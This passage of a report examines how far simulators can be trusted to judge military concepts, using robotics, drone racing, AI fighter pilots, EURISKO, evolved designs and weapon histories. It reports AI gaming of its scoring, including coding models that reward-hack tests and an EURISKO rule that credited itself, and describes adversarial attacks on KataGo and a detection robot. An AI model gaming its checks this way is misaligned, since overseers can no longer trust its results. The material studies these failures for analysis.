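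The researchers compared the two sets of scores with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the real scores rise in a perfect straight line with the simulated ones and 0 if there is no such relationship. They first used essentially the same simulator settings as a 2019 public robotics competition. For the rate at which robots reached their goal, the correlation was only 0.18. All but one of the programs succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also accounted for how direct the robot's path was, had a correlation of 0.603, but 9 of the 36 possible pairs of programs still changed order between simulation and reality.

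Much of the trouble came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. The programs had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them. Because the simulator measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, some of these paths were recorded as shorter than any route a real robot could take.

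Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the second score, and cut the number of reversed pairs from 9 to 5. Adding random error made the simulator a worse predictor even though real robots do make movement errors, so the researchers suspect that their model of those errors was unrealistic.

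The improved figures are probably too favourable, because the team picked the settings that best matched its 405 real runs and then reported the match with those same runs. It never tested the corrected simulator on new programs or in another real room. The sample of nine programs is also small, so the usual 95 per cent interval around the correlation of 0.844 is wide, roughly 0.41 to 0.97, even before allowing for the team having picked the best of 22 settings.

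The sliding flaw distorted the simulator's scores more than it hurt the robots' real performance. The three programs trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 for real path efficiency, within the 0.33 to 0.74 range of the six trained without it. Kadian and colleagues nevertheless write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The original simulator gave two of the programs trained with sliding 0.80. It ranked the program that performed best in reality first, but only by 0.81 to 0.80. After the correction, the margin was 0.70 to 0.64.

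More recent simulators have produced higher correlations, though for other tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real trials from a separate project and found a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three object-handling tasks.

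In the earlier example of a search through 10,000 concepts, the best had a true value of 3.85. Under that example's assumptions, the concept that scores highest in simulation has an average true value of 3.85 times the correlation between simulated and true scores. A correlation of 0.18 gives 0.7, one of 0.844 gives 3.2 and one of 0.96 gives 3.7. A simulator with the highest of these correlations would therefore, on average, pick a concept almost as good as the best one.

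But the calculation assumes that a correlation measured on a few methods holds for all 10,000 candidates. Researchers usually measure it on methods that vary widely in quality, which are easy to tell apart. An optimiser has to separate the best candidates from the nearly best, and it may reach designs unlike any the researchers tested. A robotics team can check the top candidate by running it on the robot for an afternoon.

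### Drone races against human champions

Racing drones fly close to their physical limits, where small errors in a model are most likely to cause a crash. Human pilots steer them using video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat human champions at this sport. Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer during races. Its control policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, with 100 drones flying in parallel, in 50 minutes on a single workstation.

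A policy trained only in the original simulator would have flown badly in the real world. Fast flight blurs the camera image, so Swift's estimate of its own position drifts. The simulator also left out some of the forces on the drone. The researchers therefore flew an early version of the policy around the real track while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. From about 50 seconds of flight data, they built one residual model of the errors in Swift's position estimate and another of the missing forces. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further. A second round of corrections made almost no difference.

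Kaufmann and colleagues state that they fine-tuned Swift's policy on real data instead of randomising the drone's dynamics. Aljalbout and colleagues nevertheless list Swift among the successes of domain randomisation.

The researchers also compared Swift with three other approaches in simulators of varying realism. These were a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a similar policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a path calculated in advance to be the fastest possible. In the idealised simulator all of them finished, and the conventional controller flew the fastest lap. When the researchers added realistic aerodynamics or position errors, Swift still finished, with slightly slower times, but none of the alternatives completed a single lap, including the controller that had been fastest.

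This comparison favoured Swift, which had already trained on the real-world data. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore gave the other approaches the same data on position errors and repeated the test with idealised aerodynamics. All of them got further around the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

In the real races, Swift raced a human pilot over three laps of a 75-metre course. The three opponents, all champions, had practised on the track for a week. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also recorded the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its 10 defeats, 4 followed a collision with the opponent, 4 followed a collision with a gate, and only 2 were because it was slower. Swift had no information about its opponent's position, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. A change in lighting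 could also make it fail, because it depended on the track looking as it had during training.

A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned the external cameras that had helped to correct Swift's simulator, so teams had to do all their tuning with the drone's own sensors. Robin Ferede, a member of the winning team from Delft University of Technology, told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that the team had earlier tried to train controllers on mathematically optimal flights. These controllers worked perfectly in simulation but crashed the real drone, and a gap between simulation and reality remained however much the team improved its model. The team then switched to learning by trial and error, with heavy domain randomisation.

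In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) varied the properties of the simulated drone by 40 to 50 per cent when training most of their controllers. The fastest controller trained with narrower ranges for several properties, as little as 15 per cent for some. The more reliable controllers were slower, which is consistent with a trade-off between robustness and speed, although the team also changed other training settings between controllers.

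The simulator predicted average lap times closely, but it predicted crash rates less well because it left out the errors in visual position estimates that caused some of the real crashes. A combat simulator might likewise predict accurately how fast a brigade moves when all goes well, but not how often something goes wrong.

The Delft drone beat three human world champions in successive knockout races. The results list no finishing time for any of the three humans, and none for either competitor in the final, so crashes probably decided the races more than speed did. The team also kept adjusting the drone using what it learned on the real track. After a crash or a repair, the team flew a lap with one of its safer controllers and used the recorded images to recalibrate the camera. According to Ferede, the team also adjusted the controller between races.

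At the next championship, in January 2026, a human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, beat an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four, as Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. In the last race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. It lost despite setting the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the institute's team, said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and that air disturbed by a nearby drone could upset the sensors. The team had trained its models with simulated disturbances, but Al Shehhi said that in real races "you only discover the problems after the flight".

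### From simulated dogfights to real fighter aircraft

In a dogfight, aircraft fight within sight of each other, and flight physics strongly influences who wins. DARPA began with simulated dogfights in its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, where AI programs flew F-16s against each other. The winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a virtual-reality simulator. Loper and Sitterle take this as a sign that AI pilots may surpass human ability.

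The trials left out much of what makes air combat difficult. Each program received its opponent's exact position and speed, so it never had to find the other aircraft or deal with unreliable sensor readings. The simulator did not track individual shells, and a program scored hits by keeping its aircraft's nose pointed at the opponent within a set range. The winner relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. It showed great skill at the game, but some of its advantage over the human came from the simulation's rules.

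DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified for flight research. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first AI flights to early December 2022. Less than three years earlier, the programme's software had flown only simulated aircraft. Engineers had to keep revising the flight-critical software during the 2022 and 2023 flights. In 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, which showed that the software could control a real fighter close to another aircraft. Because DARPA did not announce who won, the flights did not establish how much of the software's simulated advantage remained.

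The Air Force grew confident enough in the AI-controlled X-62A to fly its most senior civilian, Secretary Frank Kendall, in it. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes the flight, in which the X-62A pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI program trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the same aircraft (Army Recognition, 2026).

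For most of this time, the AI had an easier view than a human pilot has. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's next air combat programme until July 2026, told Aerospace America that the programs on the X-62A had "perfect" information and used simulated sensors. He added that all the earlier military research on AI in air combat had substituted some kind of simulation for what a human pilot would experience.

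*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes tests in April 2026 in which an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data directly to the AI. The AI completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. This is good evidence that the software can work with a real sensor, but a fault could easily go unseen in 27 attempts. If a fault occurred at random in one intercept out of 20, there would be a 25 per cent chance of not seeing it in 27. Engineers would need about 59 intercepts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

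Valpiani's programme, AI Reinforcements (AIR), is aimed at combat beyond visual range. At such distances pilots know about the enemy only from radar, other sensors and messages from friendly aircraft. They have to decide when to fire and when to turn away while unsure where the enemy is and what it intends. DARPA's *AIR*, the programme's official description, lists problems that earlier research had avoided, including larger engagements, uncertain knowledge of both sides, and deception. The first X-62A flights mainly tested whether the software could handle the physics. AIR is supposed to test it against an enemy's choices and deception as well.

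AIR began flying only recently. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program had controlled one of several standard F-16s that the Air Force had modified for this. A human pilot took off, handed over control and took it back for the landing. By then, according to Aerospace America, DARPA had invested over $132 million in AIR, and the AI programs had trained for thousands of hours in simulation.

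Valpiani set out a sequence of tests like the one human pilots go through. It starts with dogfights, moves to one-on-one combat at growing distances, and then adds wingmen until four aircraft face four. New human pilots may need one to two years to become proficient at the last stage. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, the new programme manager, Patrick Highland, confirms the planned move from single aircraft to groups.

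The July announcement included no results from live tests of combat beyond visual range, and Valpiani said in the announcement that "many hard questions remain". In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems, and combat at longer range as the next step. The longer-range tests will use real aircraft, sensors and radio links but simulated missiles, so the number of aircraft counted as shot down will still depend on a model of how missiles fly and how well jamming and decoys work against them.

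### What carries over to operational concepts

An armed force can use the roboticists' method to test the physical parts of a concept. It can fly a formation of drones over a test range, compare the flights with the simulator's predictions, correct the simulator and fly again the next day. It can measure radio range, fuel use, turning circles and the time to reload a launcher this way. A test range costs far more than a laboratory, as the AIR budget shows, but the trials cost little compared with a war and can be repeated.

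The corrections worked because the conditions were repeated. Swift needed only 50 seconds of real flight because it then raced on the same track, with the same type of drone and the same sensors. A campaign against a hostile state happens only once, and if the first week shows that the simulator was wrong, the enemy will also have learned from that week. A test like the one by Kadian and colleagues would require trying each of nine operational concepts several times in a real war against the same enemy.

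Remedies for an inaccurate simulator work less well when people are the main source of the inaccuracy. Domain randomisation, for example, can handle uncertainty about a drone's drag by varying it across a range in simulation, but nobody can choose a range that is sure to include an enemy's response to a new concept.

Records of past wars can partly substitute for system identification. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a test called offline replay, in which engineers feed the commands from a real run into the simulator and measure how far the simulated robot strays from the recorded path. Analysts could do the same with the orders from a past battle, but they would face the problem of the block on the table. A defeat might have come from low morale, poor supply or both, and simulators with each of these settings could reproduce the old battle but produce different results for a new concept.

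A planning staff that tests a concept piece by piece and trusts the simulator to put the pieces together may still run into this problem. The 2026 championship in Abu Dhabi gives a small example. Before the final, organisers launched four autonomous drones at once on one course, none of them trying to stop the others. Dajani reports that two hit gates almost immediately and another spun off course, so only one finished.

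## Optimisers that exploit simulators, and opponents that exploit optimisers

The robots that slid along simulated walls are an example of simulator exploitation, which means scoring well by using an error in how the simulator models reality. Nobody programmed them to do this, but training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that relies on such an error. A combat simulator has far more rules that could be wrong, and a search for new ways of fighting tries them in combinations that the simulator's builders never considered. The finished design can also have weaknesses that an opponent may find even if they never appeared in millions of practice games.

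### EURISKO's winning fleets

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame set in the science-fiction world of Traveller. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, following more than 100 pages of rules on armour, engines, weapons and fuel. The battles required little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won. A program called EURISKO designed Lenat's fleet (Lenat, 1983), and neither he nor anyone else connected with the program had ever played the game.

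A ship had about 50 settings with roughly ten possible values each, so EURISKO could not try every fleet. Lenat gave it 146 concepts, such as armour and missiles, and a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 giant ships made the best fleet, and most human entrants brought something similar. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, compared the winner with the loser and turned the difference into a rule of thumb, such as "more armour is better". These rules guided its next changes.

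Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports about 10,000 simulated battles. Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted rules that looked wrong and promoted those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40, although he wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs.

Of the resulting fleet's 96 ships, 75 were slow, heavily armoured vessels with dozens of small weapon batteries, mostly missiles, in place of a big gun. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a listing collins355 posted on a game publisher's forum, gives their size as 11,100 tons and their hulls as converted asteroids. Most ships in the fleet also carried a single laser, only to absorb hits, because the game allotted damage unrealistically. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of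 ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first such hit left 100 and the ship could still fight at full strength.

EURISKO's fleet included one ship so small and agile that no normal enemy could hit it. The program came across this design when a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle after the rest of its fleet had gone. EURISKO's fleet also included a couple of slow, unarmoured ships whose only use was to shoot down such a boat if an opponent brought one.

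In a typical tournament battle, the enemy's 20 ships sank 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. EURISKO had 70 ships left to the enemy's 11 after the second exchange and 46 to 1 after the fourth, and the fifth ended the battle. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The finalist had a fleet rather similar to EURISKO's, with heavy armour and few large weapons. He also resigned, after Lenat pointed out that if EURISKO began to lose, it could leave the unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and start again as often as necessary.

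The organisers changed the rules for 1982. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of the changes by Housman (1982), describes the problems with the old rules. Missiles cost and weighed nothing, and their launchers never ran out. Some games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result. Housman proposed to limit ammunition, abolish repairs and give every ship some chance of being hit. Like EURISKO, human players had been exploiting the game. Housman complained that they had been buying weapons "not to fight with" but to take advantage of the damage rules, and using robot pilots to get round a limit on pilots.

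The new rules made most of the 1981 tricks useless and made new ones possible. According to Johnson, the organisers announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. EURISKO still had its more general rules of thumb, such as choosing a nearly extreme value for each setting. Most of the ships in its new fleet were very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the year before. Experienced players jeered at both fleets, but both won. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

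Some people doubt how much of this the program did. A contributor to the forum discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that crediting the program with even 40 per cent is too generous, since Lenat was promoting his software. In 2023 White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the long-lost code had been found in a Stanford archive, and another enthusiast has since run it. The program was real, but running it does not settle how much Lenat's morning reviews contributed.

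Lenat called EURISKO's discoveries "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights", and thought that any 100-page model of the world was bound to contain some. Human players filled the gaps in the rules with their ideas of what a real fleet looks like. EURISKO designed its fleets without those ideas, which helped it win the game but would have made its advice dangerous to a navy.

### Other exploited simulators

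*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose programs improve designs by mutation and selection. In one, Robert Feldt used such a program in 1997 to design the control software for the cable that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. Almost at once, the program produced solutions that scored as nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. They braked with so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing when a real aircraft would have broken apart.

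In a student tournament the same year, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry won many games by playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. In a wargame between AI agents, one side could similarly win by exploiting a flaw in the other's software rather than by defeating its forces.

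Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often exploitation happens. It is also biased towards flaws that somebody noticed. Feldt, for example, became suspicious because the results were too good and came too soon. A flaw that made a concept look 10 per cent better than it was would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Whether stronger models exploit faulty scoring more or less

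Johnson describes a rule of thumb in EURISKO that exploited the program's own scoring system. The rule did nothing useful, but its value kept rising because it found the most valuable concepts in memory and entered its own name as their creator.

Researchers now call this reward hacking, and they study it mostly in language models that write software. A model can sometimes pass the automatic tests that score its software without solving the problem. Findings from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether stronger models do this less. If they do, simulator exploitation might become less of a worry as AI improves.

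*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports the largest increase. All the Anthropic models in the comparison appeared to pass the same 49 programming tasks, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by reward hacking on 12 of them and the later Claude Fable 5 on 36. The rise was general, though not perfectly steady, among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. However, the tests did not control for access to the internet or to a project's edit history, where a model may find the answer. The paper therefore treats the trend as specific to these tests, not as a property of the models.

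*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite. It compared models' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests. Even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests, but the stronger models' scores fell less. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in hacking over time, although Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. All three commercial coding agents it examined hacked far more often on the ambiguous problems (only 9) than on the clear ones (145).

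The type of training may affect reward hacking more than the strength of the model does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured reward-hacking rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error to maximise a score. The related model DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison suggestive and draws no general conclusion about model size. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is the closest of these results to a score-driven search for military concepts.

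These findings are compatible if a stronger model is better both at doing a task properly and at finding a way round it. Which it does would then depend on how hard the task is and what flaws it can exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, which supports this view.

Training models to be honest could reduce cheating on programming tests but leave exploitation of combat simulators much as it was. Editing the tests on a programming task breaks a rule that a model may well have learned to follow, whereas exploiting weightless missiles in a simulator breaks no rule, and the model may have no way to detect that they are an error.

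### Soldiers and laser tag

Live exercises also have flaws that participants can exploit. Since the early 1980s the US Army has trained with a laser-tag system called MILES. *Army to Replace 'Laser Tag' System for Soldier Training* (Magnuson, 2023) reports criticisms by Ray Chandler, a former sergeant major of the Army who now works for Lockheed Martin. He says that a leaf or a raindrop can deflect the beam, and that a cardboard box stops it, though the box would not stop a bullet. Lockheed Martin was competing to supply the replacement, so Chandler had a reason to emphasise the faults, but cardboard does block laser light.

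Chandler described the flaw but did not estimate how often soldiers exploit it. Any soldier who has noticed it has a good reason to use a bush as if it were armour. If beams failed at random, the errors would affect both sides and largely cancel out in a big exercise. But deliberately exploiting the flaw favours the side that knows the equipment better, such as a mock enemy that wears it all year.

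MILES also cannot represent artillery or other indirect fire, and Chandler said it covers only about 45 per cent of a brigade training at a centre. An AI system trained on records of these exercises could easily learn to treat foliage as good protection and artillery as almost irrelevant. The Army hoped to field a replacement in about 2027.

### The attack on KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself and was far better than any human. The rules of Go are complete and KataGo could consider every legal move, so it did not have the problem of moves missing from the model. In theory, idealised self-play leads to an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can exploit.

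Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo, which stayed fixed. The attacker could see how KataGo's neural network responded to any position, but not the network's internal workings. Go programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations, and normally assume that the opponent chooses moves the same way. The attacker instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, it moved on to stronger versions that also searched further ahead.

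The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting under the scoring rules. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. This won 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked the attack by forbidding such early passes, then trained the attacker again.

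The second attack was different and much more effective. The attacker led KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed loop, then captured the whole group because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Deeper search helped only partly, since KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten million positions per move.

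The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Its strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could use it unaided to win consistently.

An enemy who wanted to do the same to an AI planner would ideally have a stolen or bought copy of it and time to play many practice games, since war itself offers very few chances to practise. But the attack's success against other programs suggests that the enemy might be able to practise on a similar planner instead, and an officer who had learned the attack could use it without a computer.

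KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games. The developer then added positions from that attack too, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Both attacks were variations on the closed loop. The extra training made KataGo harder to beat and may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the developer knew the weakness, had fixed rules and could generate as many practice games as the computers allowed, whereas a general staff trying to protect its planner would have none of these advantages.

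### Marines disguised as trees

People can also find such weaknesses without computing. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre, describes how a DARPA team spent six days with a group of Marines, training a robot to detect people. Business Insider reports that the Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up disguised as a fir tree. None of the eight Marines was detected, according to DARPA's Phil Root in a passage of the book quoted in PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023).

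The press reports all rest on the same passage, which describes one day's game, not a measured trial. The robot probably failed to detect Marines who somersaulted or hid under boxes because it had learned what people look like when they walk normally. Engineers could add these tactics to its training data, but the Marines would presumably find other ways to evade it.

A constructive simulation probably would not have revealed the problem, because the simulated Marines would have had a box only if a programmer had thought to include one.

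### Whether patches are enough

Software engineers can reasonably reply that a flaw can be fixed once it is found, so a program that finds flaws is useful. Fixing flaws this way has often worked. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam at impossible speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies, which gave them free energy through errors in the simulator's arithmetic. Others flew into the air after knocking two of their own corners together. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims fixed these errors, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

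William Punch and a group of physicists had less luck when they used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The physicists could see that the answers were wrong because they knew that atoms cannot share a point. An officer who watches an unfamiliar concept win has no such knowledge, since nobody has seen the war it is meant for. Each patch also adds a rule that can combine with the old ones in unexpected ways, as happened in the 1982 tournament. And because reviewers will patch the absurd exploits first, the ones that remain after several rounds are those that look like sound military practice.

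### Telling an exploit from a discovery

Rejecting every strange design would be a mistake too. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary program solved a signal-routing problem with seemingly too few rules. The experimenters expected to find a bug, so they tested the solution on every possible case, and it was correct in all of them. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, researchers asked for a simulated six-legged robot to walk without its feet touching the ground, which they thought impossible, but it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

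Hodjat's team could check every case because the problem had a finite number of them. Analysts can't do that for a combat concept, so they have to check why it succeeds. They can change the simulator's rules one at a time to see which ones the win depends on, then compare those rules with the real world. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends part of this method for language models: reporting whether a behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. For EURISKO's 1981 fleet, that would have meant giving the missiles a weight and running the battles again.

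The 1982 tournament was a rough version of that test. Heavy armour disappeared from EURISKO's fleet when the rules changed. The preference for small weapons survived, even though the new rules had made large ones much cheaper, so it is more likely to be an insight, at least within the game. Analysts still have to compare the rules with the real world, because a good concept may also fail when they change an accurate rule. For example, a plan to attack at night should do worse in a simulator where everyone can see in the dark.

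Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker against an amateur, who beat it, even though the attacker beat KataGo and KataGo would easily beat an amateur. This circle suggests that the attacker exploits a particular weakness rather than being generally strong. A planning staff could likewise run a winning concept against clumsy and eccentric versions of Red as well as the best one. This would expose a concept that wins only because of a quirk in one simulated enemy. It would not have exposed EURISKO's fleet, which beat everybody, because the errors were in rules that all the players shared. A weakness exposed this way can still be real. KataGo did lose, and an army whose enemy relied on such a program would benefit from knowing how to beat it.

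Success in the real world can also mislead if the conditions are too narrow. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip that perfectly distinguished two signals, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. A field trial of a concept should therefore vary the weather, the equipment and the troops, and allow the mock enemy to break the exercise's rules.

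Even a varied field trial cannot test every reason for a simulated victory. For example, several of EURISKO's opponents gave up after a few calculations or a round or two of fire, and a field trial cannot show whether a real admiral would do the same.

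## Weapons, soldiers and combat models measured against war records

For a few weapons, units and combat models, figures survive from both peacetime trials and real wars, so analysts can calculate the gap in performance. One missile succeeded in more than half of its production tests but only about one time in eight over Vietnam. Predictions can also be too pessimistic. Before the 1991 Gulf War, one official forecast of American deaths was almost fifty times too high.

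### The Sparrow missile

The US Navy began developing the Sparrow, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, in 1946. It was meant to destroy enemy aircraft beyond visual range, before they could shoot back. The Navy and the Air Force planned to fight this way and bought large, expensive fighters such as the F-4 Phantom to do it.

By 1968 the results in Vietnam were so poor that the Navy sent Captain Frank Ault to examine the whole system, from the factory to the cockpit. His report, Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), gives the Sparrow's success rate at each stage of a shot:

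| Stage | Production tests | Fleet practice firings | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system and missile both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Missile fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew does its part correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole shot (product of the above) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

More than half of the decline happened before combat. The overall rate fell by a factor of 2.5 between the production tests and the fleet's practice firings in the United States, and by a further factor of 1.8 in combat. The first drop came largely from routine problems with storage, handling and repair. A guidance unit sent back to the United States for repair was out of use for about nine months, and until July 1968 the Navy had no programme for overhauling the control system in one version of the F-4.

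Crews were the biggest new source of failure in combat. Fighter squadrons also had to fly bombing missions, which left less time to train for air combat. Engineers had designed the fire-control computer for attacks on high-flying bombers that held a steady course, but the North Vietnamese flew small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. Crews therefore often fired when the missile had no chance of reaching its target.

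The rules of engagement removed much of the Sparrow's advantage in range. Crews could not reliably tell friend from enemy at a distance, so commanders tightly restricted long-range shots. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005) counts 73 kills with radar-guided missiles, mostly Sparrows, in the Vietnam War and two Arab-Israeli wars, 69 of them within visual range. Only 61 of the 632 shots were at longer range, and 4 of those succeeded. A simulator with a perfect model of the missile would still have overrated the concept if its pilots always knew which distant aircraft were hostile.

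*All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015) is named after a belief that persisted among senior Air Force leaders despite missile failures in combat. Fairly junior officers pushed successfully for a gun on the F-4 Phantom, and in May 1967 Phantoms flew towards Hanoi with one mounted externally.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three separate faults. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* explains that warships had become much better protected since the First World War, so American designers wanted a torpedo that would explode below a ship's keel. A magnetic exploder was supposed to set it off as it passed under the hull, and it also had a mechanical trigger that worked on contact.

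Pre-war tests missed three faults in the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. Live torpedoes were heavier than the ones the Navy had tested, so they ran too deep. The magnetic exploder worked in North American waters but not in the Pacific, where the Earth's magnetic field is different. The mechanical trigger often bent on impact instead of setting off the charge. The programme cites estimates that 50 to 80 per cent of Mark 14s failed.

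Each fault also made the others harder to find. A torpedo that ran under a ship without exploding might have been too deep or had a bad magnetic exploder, and because it never touched the hull, its failure couldn't show whether the contact trigger worked. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Navy acknowledged in August 1942 that the torpedo ran 10 feet too deep, in June 1943 ordered crews to disable the magnetic exploder, and in September 1943 fixed the contact trigger. Before the June order, many captains had already been switching off the magnetic exploder once they were out of sight of land.

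It therefore took 21 months of war to correct a torpedo that had been in development since the 1920s. Part of the delay came from senior officers misreading combat results. They blamed the crews' seamanship until Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood ordered realistic trials. The historian Clay Blair, quoted in Zimmerman (2013), writes that the fleet discovered and fixed each defect itself, against the "stubborn opposition" of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo.

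The Navy needed a few firings with the real warhead, in the Pacific, at something as solid as a ship. A thousand more firings with a light warhead in home waters would only have made the wrong answer more precise, as extra runs of a simulator would.

### Soldiers under fire

Firing-range tests can measure a rifle's performance, but not how fear affects the person aiming it. Wargaming Miscellany (2019), a hobbyist's blog, makes this point when introducing *The Stress of Battle* by David Rowland, a British defence analyst who tried to measure that effect from historical records.

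Rowland compared field trials, in which soldiers fought mock battles with lasers in place of bullets, with records of real battles involving similar weapons, numbers and ground. The trials showed how many attackers each defending weapon "hit". Dividing the casualties per weapon in battle by those in the trial gives a ratio, which would be 1 if soldiers did as well in combat as in the trial. Rowland found that they did much worse, and he called the shortfall combat degradation. A modeller can multiply trial results by this ratio to get a more realistic estimate of the casualties a defended position would inflict on attackers.

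The analyst matches the other conditions and attributes any remaining difference to stress. Some of that difference may have other causes, such as poor visibility that nobody recorded, or leaves that blocked laser beams in the trial. An average can also hide large differences between people. ISMOR, a symposium for military analysts, lists a paper by Rowland and A. Richardson on how heroism affects combat effectiveness. If a few unusually brave soldiers do most of the damage, the average ratio will be a poor guide to what any one platoon will do.

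### Lanchester's equations

Many models of whole battles use equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red troops still fighting, and let b and r be the rates at which one Blue or one Red soldier causes losses. If everyone can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

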